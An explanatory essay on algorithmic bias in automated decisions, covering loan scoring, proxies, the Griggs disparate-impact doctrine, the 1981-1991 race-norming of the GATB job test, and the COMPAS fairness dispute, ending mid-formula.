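# Whether bias can be separated from legitimate signal in automated decisions

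## What bias, signal and proxy mean in an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer program to decide, or help decide, how an organisation treats a person, such as whether a bank lends to her, an employer interviews her or a court grants her bail. Most such programs make predictions by turning facts about a person into a score, which the organisation acts on. Critics object that many of these scores disadvantage people because of race, sex or origin, and research on this complaint is called algorithmic bias or algorithmic fairness. A common reply is that engineers should remove the bias and keep whatever predicts the outcome. Whether anyone can do so depends on what "bias" means, and people use the word loosely. The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) applies it to results that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise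 disparate". Lawyers and statisticians would not treat these adjectives as synonyms.

### One loan application, stage by stage

A woman applies to a bank for a personal loan of $10,000 (her case and its figures are invented). The bank wants to predict whether she will fail to repay it, and this outcome is the target. The target is not recorded directly, so the bank uses a label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as whether a past borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. It collects its past borrowers' labels and their inputs, such as income, debts, payment history, years in the current job and postcode. A fitting procedure then searches for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the inputs, and this formula is the model. The model gives the applicant a score, an estimated 22% chance of default. The bank refuses everyone who scores above a threshold of 20%, so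 it refuses her.

In a partly automated decision, an employee may have the power to overrule the score. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, still treats many of the risks as similar to those of fully automated decisions, because people tend to follow a computer's advice.

Bias can enter through the choice of target, before anyone fits a formula. The bank chose repayment, but it could have chosen profit, which counts late fees as a gain and would rank the same people differently. In an employment example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, a company that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will mark down people who live far from work. If immigrants are on average poorer and live further away, that definition counts against them even where they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

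Labels reflect the habits of the people who recorded them. If branch staff quietly extend the deadline for borrowers they know and log a missed payment for everyone else, the label measures the staff's leniency as well as the borrowers' conduct. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had this problem in the 1980s, when it built a program to sort applications and fitted it to its past admission files. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done the same.

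The sample may also be unrepresentative. The bank has labels only for people it lent to, and if past managers rejected most applicants from one district, the few they accepted are a poor guide to the rest. Police records can have the opposite problem, because officers record more crime in neighbourhoods they watch more closely, and a model fitted to those records will overestimate the danger there. The choice of inputs also matters, because a fact the bank never collects cannot count in an applicant's favour. If a payment history covers credit cards but not rent, a tenant who has paid on time for ten years looks like someone with no record.

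The bank then sets a threshold by judging how many sound borrowers it will refuse in order to avoid one default. Had it chosen 25% instead of 20%, the applicant would have had her loan. After the decision, the score also helps to produce the labels to which the bank will fit its next model. A poor credit rating raises the interest a person pays, which makes financial distress more likely, as Swisher points out in the law-review essay *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*.

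There is some experimental evidence on which of these entry points matters most. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered the training data in seven data sets, five of them tables and two collections of medical images. They removed part or all of the disadvantaged group, switched a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or made the other inputs more or less informative about group membership. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation did less harm than is usually supposed, while wrong labels combined with proxies could do far more. However, the "unbiased" test data were unbiased only in the sense that the researchers had not altered them. One of the seven sets records reoffending, and Ceccon and colleagues themselves note that policing skews crime data.

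### Counting the errors

Suppose the bank runs its model on 100 applicants and somehow knows whether each would have repaid the loan. Flagging an applicant here means predicting default and refusing the loan.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (refused) | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Not flagged (approved) | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Twenty of the 100 would default, so the base rate is 20%. The model flags 12 of the 80 who would repay, a false positive rate of 15%. It misses 8 of the 20 who would default, a false negative rate of 40%. Of the 24 people it flags, 12 would have repaid, so the false discovery rate is 50%.

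The 15% and the 50% both count the same twelve people, who would have repaid but were refused. They are 15% of everyone who would repay and 50% of everyone refused. The bank can truthfully report that it turns away few good customers, and a refused applicant can truthfully reply that half of those refused were good customers. To compare two groups, one makes a table for each and compares the rates, but when the groups' base rates differ, some of these rates generally can't be equal if others are.

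A real lender cannot fill in the whole table because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its own records supply only the row for approved applicants, the 8 and the 68, and it cannot calculate any of the four rates from that row alone. To estimate them, it must use data from other lenders, make assumptions, or lend to some people the model would refuse.

### Three meanings of bias

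A score is statistically biased if it systematically departs from the truth, for everyone or for one group. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 20%, one in five men defaults but only one in eight women does. The score then overstates the women's risk. Stoyanovich uses a narrower definition in *DS-GA 3001.009*, a university course on responsible data science, where a model is statistically biased if it does not summarise the data correctly. The two definitions differ whenever the labels are wrong. For example, the medical school's program may well have summarised its admission files correctly, which would make it unbiased under the narrower definition.

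In the legal sense, bias is a difference that the law forbids. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability as protected attributes in the United States and adds that the exact list varies by law.

The moral sense of bias covers any objectionable difference, whether or not a statute prohibits it. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses "discrimination" for objectionable or illegal distinctions and "differentiation" for neutral ones. He also warns that most discrimination statutes would not apply to a system that sorts people into new classes that correlate with no protected attribute, even though such a system can reinforce social inequality. Some moral complaints involve no comparison between groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* counts these as part of the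 same debate. For example, an applicant may object to how a bank treated her without claiming that it treated anyone else better.

A score can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose women in the bank's files default less often than men with the same income and debts. Adding sex to the inputs would improve predictions for both sexes and reduce the statistical bias, but US credit law forbids the bank to treat applicants differently by sex. A model fitted to recession years might overstate everybody's risk by five percentage points, which is statistical bias but need not disadvantage one group relative to another. Now suppose that people whose parents once went bankrupt default more often, and that such parents are equally common in every protected group. Using this fact would make the score more accurate without breaking any discrimination law, yet many people would think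 it wrong to refuse someone a loan because of a parent's bankruptcy.

The law can also forbid what some people consider morally justified. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side, a 2026 federal rule bars lenders from certain credit programmes aimed at groups with documented disadvantages, and civil-rights organisations are defending those programmes in court as a remedy for discrimination.

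An engineer told to remove the bias therefore does not yet know what to do. In the example of sex and default, she would add an input to remove bias in the statistical sense, but leave it out to remove bias in the legal sense.

### Two conditions for legitimate signal

Legitimate signal, which the engineer should keep, is information that predicts the true target and that the decision-maker may acceptably use. An applicant's star sign is harmless, but it isn't legitimate signal because it doesn't predict whether she will repay a loan. Her sex may help predict repayment, but it isn't legitimate signal either, because the bank is not allowed to use it.

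Data can test only the first condition. The bank can fit the model with and without postcode and compare how well the two versions predict outcomes for borrowers left out of the fitting. But this test checks predictions against the label, so it can show only that postcode predicts recorded arrears. Concluding that postcode predicts true inability to pay also requires an argument about how the bank obtained its records.

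No such experiment settles admissibility. Statistics can help, for instance by showing how closely postcode follows race in a given city, but they do not determine how close is too close. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. Swisher describes the figure as a policy choice, not one derived from first principles. In the typical dispute he describes over a single input, a plaintiff calls postcode a stand-in for race, the employer answers that it predicts commuting time, and both statements may be true.

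### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law approaches admissibility through two doctrines, and one case shows both. Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four departments reserved for whites. This is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

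Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in employment, took effect on 2 July 1965. That year the company dropped the racial rule and required a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. Starting on 2 July, newcomers to the better departments also had to pass two aptitude tests. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would fail. The requirements did not mention race, but in North Carolina 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, according to the 1960 census. In a separate case before the federal employment commission, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a set of tests that included the same two.

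The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose and upheld the requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment without dissent. "The touchstone is business necessity", Chief Justice Burger wrote. Under his opinion, a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. A vice president testified only that the company had thought the requirements would improve the workforce in general, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions. This second doctrine, disparate impact, applies to neutral practices that burden one group more and lack sufficient justification.

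The diploma and the tests failed the prediction condition, which made *Griggs* a comparatively easy case. The Court said that employers need not hire less qualified applicants, but that Congress required the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" (Teaching American History, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, 1971). A case is harder when a criterion does predict performance but still excludes more of one group. In such cases, the legal question became whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the employer's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Models complicate that inquiry because, as Swisher notes, a plaintiff may be unable to name the one practice that caused a disparity when a hundred inputs jointly produced it.

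The two doctrines can conflict. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) observe that a designer can always equalise outcomes between groups by deliberately treating their members differently, but this removes disparate impact by introducing disparate treatment. Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, traces the conflict to two principles behind discrimination law. Anti-classification holds that decisions should not sort people by protected attribute at all, while anti-subordination holds that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires some attention to who belongs to which. In a lawsuit based on this conflict, the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association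 sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

For the loan applicant, the answer now depends on the date and the type of loan. Federal credit regulations had contained an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). At least two lawsuits challenge the rule, and NCLC, a consumer group, is acting for plaintiffs against it. Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and state law, and a lender who picks a proxy to discriminate still commits disparate treatment (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). If the bank's use of postcode lowers approvals among Black applicants without good reason, a mortgage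 applicant may have a federal claim where a personal-loan applicant no longer has one under the credit regulation, even if the scores and error rates are identical.

### Why deleting an attribute leaves the information

The simplest response is unawareness, which means leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs and changing nothing else. This fits the anti-classification principle. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a legal defence along these lines, which would have shielded lenders and landlords from disparate-impact claims if their models used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020. Xiang reports that machine-learning researchers widely consider unawareness naive.

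A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. Occupation is an obvious proxy for sex. According to *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, several inputs that each reveal only a little about the attribute can reveal it accurately when combined.

Simple arithmetic shows how fast this happens. Imagine two groups of equal size, A and B, and 11 yes-or-no inputs. Each input points to a person's true group 60% of the time, hardly better than a coin, and the inputs err independently of one another. Guess the group by majority vote. The guess is right when at least 6 of the 11 inputs point the right way, and the probability of that is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

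C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k),

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 11. The sum comes to about 0.75. With 101 such inputs, of which at least 51 must be right, it comes to about 0.98. On average 60.6 of the 101 point the right way, roughly ten above the halfway mark, while chance typically moves the count by only about five. As inputs accumulate, the lead grows in proportion to their number and the chance variation only with its square root.

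Real inputs such as income, postcode and occupation are not independent, and a hundred copies of a clue that is right 60% of the time would still be right only 60% of the time. How much the inputs jointly reveal about the protected attribute must therefore be measured in each data set. Ceccon and colleagues train a separate model to predict the attribute from all the other inputs and record how well it does. In the example of 101 inputs, someone who checked them one at a time for close proxies would find none to remove.

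A bank's data could reveal race without its loan model using that information. The model is trained to predict default, so information about group membership affects the score only to the extent that it helps reproduce the labels. It helps if the labels are skewed against a group, or if the group actually defaults more often for reasons that the other inputs capture badly.

Unawareness may reduce accuracy for every group, a criticism that *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) reports from earlier work. If the bank also stops recording the attribute, it can no longer draw up a separate error table for each group to check for a gap. Some researchers have tried using the attribute to fit the model but leaving it out of the finished version. Lipton and colleagues found that such methods indirectly bring back differential treatment when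 the attribute correlates with the remaining inputs.

Swisher proposes leaving a model's inputs alone and measuring the mutual information between its decisions and a protected attribute, which is how much knowing one tells an observer about the other. In his example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information is about 0.278 bits, on a scale where 0 means the decision reveals nothing about race and 1 means it reveals race completely. If the legal ceiling were, say, 0.1 bits, the model would be presumed discriminatory, and no one would have to identify the input responsible.

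The measure detects group information that unawareness leaves in place, but it does not show why that information is there. Suppose two groups are the same size, 10% of one and 50% of the other truly have the outcome, and a model predicts every case correctly. Its decisions would still carry about 0.15 bits of information about group membership, which exceeds the same ceiling.

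## Job test scores adjusted by race in the United States, 1981 to 1991

Starting in 1981, the US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, adjusted scores on a job aptitude test according to the applicant's race. It wanted to keep using the test, which predicted job performance, without putting Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991. Most experts on both sides of the debate agreed that the test was not statistically biased against Black applicants, but they disagreed about whether that made it fair.

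### From raw scores to racial percentiles

The federal government and the states jointly run the Employment Service, a free job agency. In the late 1980s it had 1,800 local offices. In the 1987 program year, about 19.2 million people registered with them, and the offices referred 6.9 million to employers and placed 3.2 million, according to *The Public Employment Service*, a chapter of a 1989 National Academies report on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). The Service developed this test in 1947 for counselling and screening. It covers cognitive, perceptual and motor abilities.

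For decades the local offices made little use of the test. They applied several low pass marks, which wasted most of its predictive value, and the Service had checked it against job performance for only a few hundred of the thousands of jobs it handled. Gottfredson recounts in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that by 1980, pooled analyses of past studies had persuaded the Service that the test was useful for nearly all of them. But Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half of one. (On a bell curve, one standard deviation below the average is the 16th percentile.) An employer who hired by raw score would hire few Black applicants and, after *Griggs*, could expect to defend the test in court. The Service feared that most employers would refuse to use it.

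It therefore introduced within-group scoring. Staff first combined an applicant's raw results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. They then converted each score to a percentile using a table for the applicant's group: Black, Hispanic or "other" (mainly white and Asian). The office referred people to employers in order of percentile. In the job family that contained many skilled trades, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. In another family, a Black applicant with 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile and ranked equally for referral, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*.

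Employers received an explanation of the method but not the conversion tables, and the reports did not show which adjustment an applicant had received. Applicants knew even less; when a man named Holman took the test in Virginia in December 1989, the handout stated that a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49 percent of test-takers nationwide. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the practice, calls this a lie, and the National Academies committee also judged it deceptive not to tell applicants about the adjustment. By 1991, about 30 state agencies were using the GATB to test some 600,000 applicants a year (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*).

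### The Justice Department's challenge

In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the Assistant Attorney General for Civil Rights, wrote to the director of the Employment Service that the race-adjusted scoring was illegal. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* sets out his reasoning. He read recent Supreme Court decisions as allowing racial preferences "only as a last resort", to remedy serious discrimination by a specific employer. But the Service gave the preference on behalf of every employer, including those that had never discriminated. Reynolds also cited a clause of Title VII under which employers don't have to give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance in their workforce.

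The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that the law permitted the score adjustments even though it did not require them. The Supreme Court had upheld voluntary preferences in traditionally segregated jobs, and one appeals court had allowed an extra 250 points for each minority candidate in a promotion exam. The appeals court case was a poor precedent for the GATB because the court had relied on evidence that the exam underpredicted how well minority candidates would perform. The extra points corrected that statistical bias, but the Employment Service believed its own test had none. The National Academies committee also saw a difficulty in that the courts had allowed employers to adopt affirmative action plans, and the Service was not the employer.

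The two departments paused their dispute in 1986, agreeing that the Service would stop extending the scoring system until a committee of the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, had examined the test and the adjustments.

### Four criteria for a fair test

The committee could draw on two decades of debate among psychologists. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces that debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prompted researchers to ask whether educational and employment tests discriminated.

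Anne Cleary proposed the first formal definition of test bias in the 1960s. It uses a regression line, the straight line that best predicts people's later performance from their test scores. Cleary considered a test biased against a group if the line for everyone consistently predicts too low a performance for that group's members, and unbiased if the same line fits every group. She applied this definition to SAT scores and college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn. However, this comparison assumes that grades measure performance accurately, and Hutchinson and Mitchell remark that the SAT may be biased but less so than the grades.

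Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. His criterion compares the share of a group that is selected with the share that would succeed:

share selected ÷ share who would succeed = the same number in every group.

If half of one group and a quarter of another would do the job well, an employer should select twice as large a share of the first group.

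Nancy Cole's 1973 criterion requires the employer to select the same proportion of the people in each group who would succeed. If selection counts as the positive prediction, this means equal false negative rates. Machine-learning researchers later reinvented the criterion as "equality of opportunity", which is one half of equalized odds.

Richard Darlington had meanwhile expressed the competing ideas in terms of correlations, which measure on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities move together. Let *a* be the correlation between group membership and performance, and *b* the correlation between test score and performance. Cleary's criterion requires the correlation between group membership and test score to equal *a* ÷ *b*, and Thorndike's requires it to equal *a*. A third condition, closely related to Cole's, requires it to equal *a* × *b*, so that group membership makes no difference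 to the scores of people who perform equally well. A fourth, which corresponds to demographic parity, requires it to be zero.

With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.5, the four permitted correlations are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A test can meet both Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria only if *a* ÷ *b* equals *a*, so either the groups do not differ in performance or the test predicts performance perfectly. Oddly, under Cleary's criterion, the worse a test predicts performance, the more strongly its scores must correlate with group membership for it to count as unbiased. Thorndike's criterion lies between Cleary's and the third condition, but Darlington did not expect psychologists to settle on it, warning that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the translation into correlations is exact only if the variables jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution.

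### How an unbiased test can make unequal errors

A hypothetical example shows how far these criteria can diverge. Suppose test scores and job performance, both measured in standard deviations, correlate at 0.3 within each of two groups, and one regression line fits both groups. The groups' average scores are 0 and −1. Each extra point of score predicts 0.3 more points of performance, so the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation on the test but by only 0.3 on the job.

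If everyone who scores above 0, the higher group's mean, is referred, 50% of the higher group and 16% of the lower group pass. If a capable worker is one who would perform above the higher group's average, 50% of the higher group and 38% of the lower group are capable. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the results for 1,000 people in each group are as follows.

| | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
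| Capable and referred | 298 | 90 |
| Capable but not referred | 202 | 292 |
| Not capable but referred | 202 | 69 |
| Not capable and not referred | 298 | 549 |

The test meets Cleary's criterion by construction, since a person from either group who scores −1 has a 38% chance of being capable. It fails Thorndike's criterion because the number of people referred divided by the number who are capable is 1 in the higher group and about 0.4 in the lower. It also fails Cole's, because 40% of capable people in the higher group get no referral, compared with 77% in the lower. The opposite error favours the higher group, where 40% of less capable people get a referral, compared with 11% in the lower group.

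The test predicts performance only weakly, so an employer who relies on it rejects some capable people who score below the cutoff. More of the lower-scoring group falls below the cutoff, so these errors affect that group more, even though nobody has altered the scores or marked anyone down. If scores predicted performance perfectly, the 16% of the lower group who passed would be the same 16% who were capable, and there would be no errors. A noisy predictor can be unbiased in Cleary's sense and still wrongly reject a larger share of one group's capable members.

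Thorndike's criterion would add 0.7 points to the lower group's scores, so that 38% of that group pass. Darlington's third condition requires people who perform equally well to have the same average score in both groups. People who perform at level *y* score 0.3*y* on average in the higher group and −1 + 0.3(*y* + 0.3), or 0.3*y* − 0.91, in the lower group. Adding 0.91 to the lower group's scores removes the difference. In general, this correction is (1 − r²) times the gap in average scores, where r is the correlation between score and performance. Within-group scoring adds the whole gap.

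| Points added to the lower group's scores | Share of the group referred | Share of its capable members referred | Share of those referred who are capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cleary) | 16% | 23% | 56% |
| 0.70 (Thorndike) | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.91 (equal scores for equal performance) | 46% | 59% | 48% |
| 1.00 (within-group scoring) | 50% | 62% | 47% |
| Higher group, for comparison | 50% | 60% | 60% |

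Cole's criterion falls between 0.91 and 1.00. As the adjustment grows, the employer sees more of the capable people in the lower-scoring group, but a smaller share of the people it sees from that group are capable.

### The council's case for adjustment

The committee published its findings in 1989 as *Fairness in Employment Testing*, edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor. It estimated that GATB scores had an average correlation of 0.3 with job performance, and that the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 for about 90% of the jobs studied. A single regression line for all workers did not underpredict the performance of Black workers and, if anything, slightly overpredicted it.

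The committee illustrated the conflict with a study of carpenters who had taken the test and whose supervisors had rated their work. It split both scores and ratings at arbitrary points.

| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on the job | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor on the job | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Among carpenters who failed the test, half of the white carpenters and a quarter of the Black carpenters were good workers. Among those who passed, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters were poor workers. By these figures, the test overpredicted Black carpenters' performance. But it would also have excluded 50% of the good Black workers, compared with 15% of the good white workers. Both findings come from the same 136 people and depend on supervisors' ratings, which are the label in this case. If supervisors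 rated Black carpenters too harshly, the ratings could account for the apparent overprediction. The National Academies committee acknowledged that its demonstration assumed the ratings were valid.

Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee had cited wrongful rejections as proof that the GATB underpredicted Black performance. The committee called this claim erroneous because low scorers of any race run the same risk of wrongful rejection. It still concluded that "the inadequacies of the technology should not fall more heavily" on groups already burdened by discrimination.

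The committee argued on practical grounds that adjusting scores only slightly weakened their prediction of job performance. In one calculation, it assumed a correlation of 0.2 between score and performance within each group, and a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups' average scores. If the Service referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, 4% of minority applicants would be referred. Within-group scoring would raise this to 20% and lower the overall correlation from 0.22 to 0.20. When the committee allowed for some overprediction of Black performance, the share of minority applicants referred rose from 3% to 18% and the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered such losses trivial if an employer hired one applicant in three, but much larger if it could choose among ten or twenty for each job.

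The right size for the correction depends on the correlation between test scores and job performance, which was disputed. The Employment Service had put it at 0.53 for one job family, according to *A concurrent validation study of the United States Employment Service's validity generalization* (1987). For a one-point score gap, the formula (1 − r²) gives a correction of 0.91 at the committee's 0.3 and 0.72 at the Service's 0.53. Within-group percentiles remove the whole gap, so they would overcorrect. The conversion tables were also unreliable because the Service had built them from convenience samples of people who already had jobs. If an employer's other requirements had already narrowed the score gap among its applicants, a national table would overcorrect.

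The committee recommended that the Service continue to adjust scores but disclose more. The Service would give each applicant a percentile, name the comparison group, and estimate the applicant's chance of above-average job performance. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, someone at the 16th percentile of all test-takers has a 38% chance and someone at the 84th has a 62% chance, a far smaller gap than the one between their percentiles. The committee also proposed studying a plan to refer everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking, so that no white applicant would lose a referral. White applicants would still face more competition once they reached the employer.

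It rejected an approach that tried to remove bias from the test itself. After a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company, Illinois had agreed to build its insurance licensing exams, where possible, from questions on which the shares of Black and white candidates answering correctly differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. Over three years the gap in scores shrank only modestly. The smallest differences tend to occur on very easy and very hard questions, and another rule in the settlement largely barred the very hard ones. Choosing questions this way also discards some of the questions that best distinguish between candidates.

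### The case against adjustment

Gottfredson, a psychologist who opposed the practice, accused the committee of presenting a political choice as a scientific finding. The carpenters' figures supported two opposite complaints, and in her view the committee had no technical reason to prefer either one. She was right on this point, because the choice depended on a judgment about who should bear the errors, which could not be made by regression alone.

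She then calculated that an adjustment would have to pass six of the eight good Black carpenters who failed the test to bring their failure rate down to about that of good white carpenters. By her estimate, it would also raise the number of poor workers who passed from 5 to 17. The test would then classify 58% of Black carpenters correctly instead of 71%, and 55% of those who passed would be poor workers. These are simulated figures for 45 people in one trade, where supervisors rated 78% of the white carpenters but only 36% of the Black carpenters as good. The gap is much narrower in the constructed example, where 44% of the additional people referred by a 0.91-point correction would be capable, compared with 6 of the 18 additional carpenters here.

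Gottfredson also objected that the adjustment did not target the people harmed by the test's errors. Those errors harm low scorers of every race, but the Service raised the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and no one else's. A capable white applicant with a low score got no help, and the lowest-scoring Black applicants gained little because only applicants already near a cutoff move above it. The committee had conceded that the errors result from low scores and not from race, which makes this objection hard to answer for anyone who thinks fairness is owed to individuals. Someone concerned mainly with groups could reply that the errors still burden one group more heavily.

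She also argued, less convincingly, that except in improbable circumstances an employer could not use the same cutoffs to equalise error rates across races among both good and poor workers. Being fair to one set of Black workers would therefore mean being unfair to the other. But in the constructed example, the 0.91-point correction brings both of the lower-scoring group's error rates to within two percentage points of the higher-scoring group's. An influential 1976 article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had also claimed that equalising both rates required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify a flaw in that reasoning.

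Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to state openly how much they valued each kind of correct and mistaken decision, and Gottfredson recommended the same approach. This would have shown where the disagreement lay, though it would not have ended the dispute. Robert Linn, another psychologist in the debate, wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models." Research on formal definitions of test fairness largely stopped that year, and Cole later described its results as disappointing.

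### The ban

According to Gottfredson, staff at the federal employment commission used the committee's reasoning to press several large companies to adjust job test scores by race. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the legislative history of the 1990 civil rights bill, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed. When the passage containing that definition became public, the sponsors of a new bill, who were already facing accusations that it would create quotas, agreed to ban the practice.

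Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers and referral agencies from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It therefore rules out every adjustment in the table above, regardless of which criterion the adjustment serves or how well it matches the test's errors. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights organisation, welcomed the ban. It had objected that ranking minority applicants only against one another implied they could not compete with everyone else (JTA's *ADL hails ban on race norming* (1991)).

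The U.S. Department of Labor ordered its contractors and grantees to end within-group scoring but let them keep using the GATB, and it committed $6 million to research on improving the test. Employers could still face disparate-impact claims but could no longer close a gap in hiring rates by changing scores. They could choose different tests, and Gottfredson suggested adding measures of certain personality traits, which would improve prediction and narrow the gap for some jobs. She expected little effect in the most cognitively demanding occupations, which are generally also the most desirable.

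## A bail and sentencing score: why fairness criteria conflict

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that courts in several parts of the United States use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, and its developer, Northpointe, disputed this. Both sides used the same records from Broward County, Florida, but judged the score by different fairness criteria, much as psychologists had judged job tests in the 1970s. Researchers soon proved that a score can almost never satisfy both sides' criteria when the two groups have different rearrest rates.

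### The Broward County figures

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to ProPublica, the software draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe, later renamed equivant, keeps the exact formula secret. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), most of the 137 answers describe a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. Each defendant receives a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, with separate scores for violence and for failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

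For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth, with an error rate of 3.75% in a random check of 400 cases. A defendant counted as a recidivist if police arrested them again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as a flag. Their final tables cover 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

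| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, the score flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it did not flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

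Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company pointed out that 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants flagged by the score were arrested again. A flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) recounts that other critics, Flores and colleagues, also found similar rearrest rates for the two races at each score level.

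Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's analyses included people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends their inclusion on the ground that the technique takes time into account. A more serious problem was discovered later. When ProPublica removed people it had followed for less than two years, it removed only those without a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the mistake, and the overall rearrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The share of flagged people with a new arrest also changes. But the false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

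The table compares the software's risk labels with later arrests and leaves out what judges did. A false positive here is a defendant whom the software marked as medium or high risk but who was not later arrested, whether or not a judge sent that person to jail.

### Three criteria and the moral claims behind them

Let A be a defendant's group and S the defendant's score. Y is 1 if the outcome occurs, Ŷ is 1 if the score flags the defendant, and each is 0 otherwise. Pr(… | …) is the probability of the first thing among people for whom the second is true.

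Demographic parity requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = Black) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = white).

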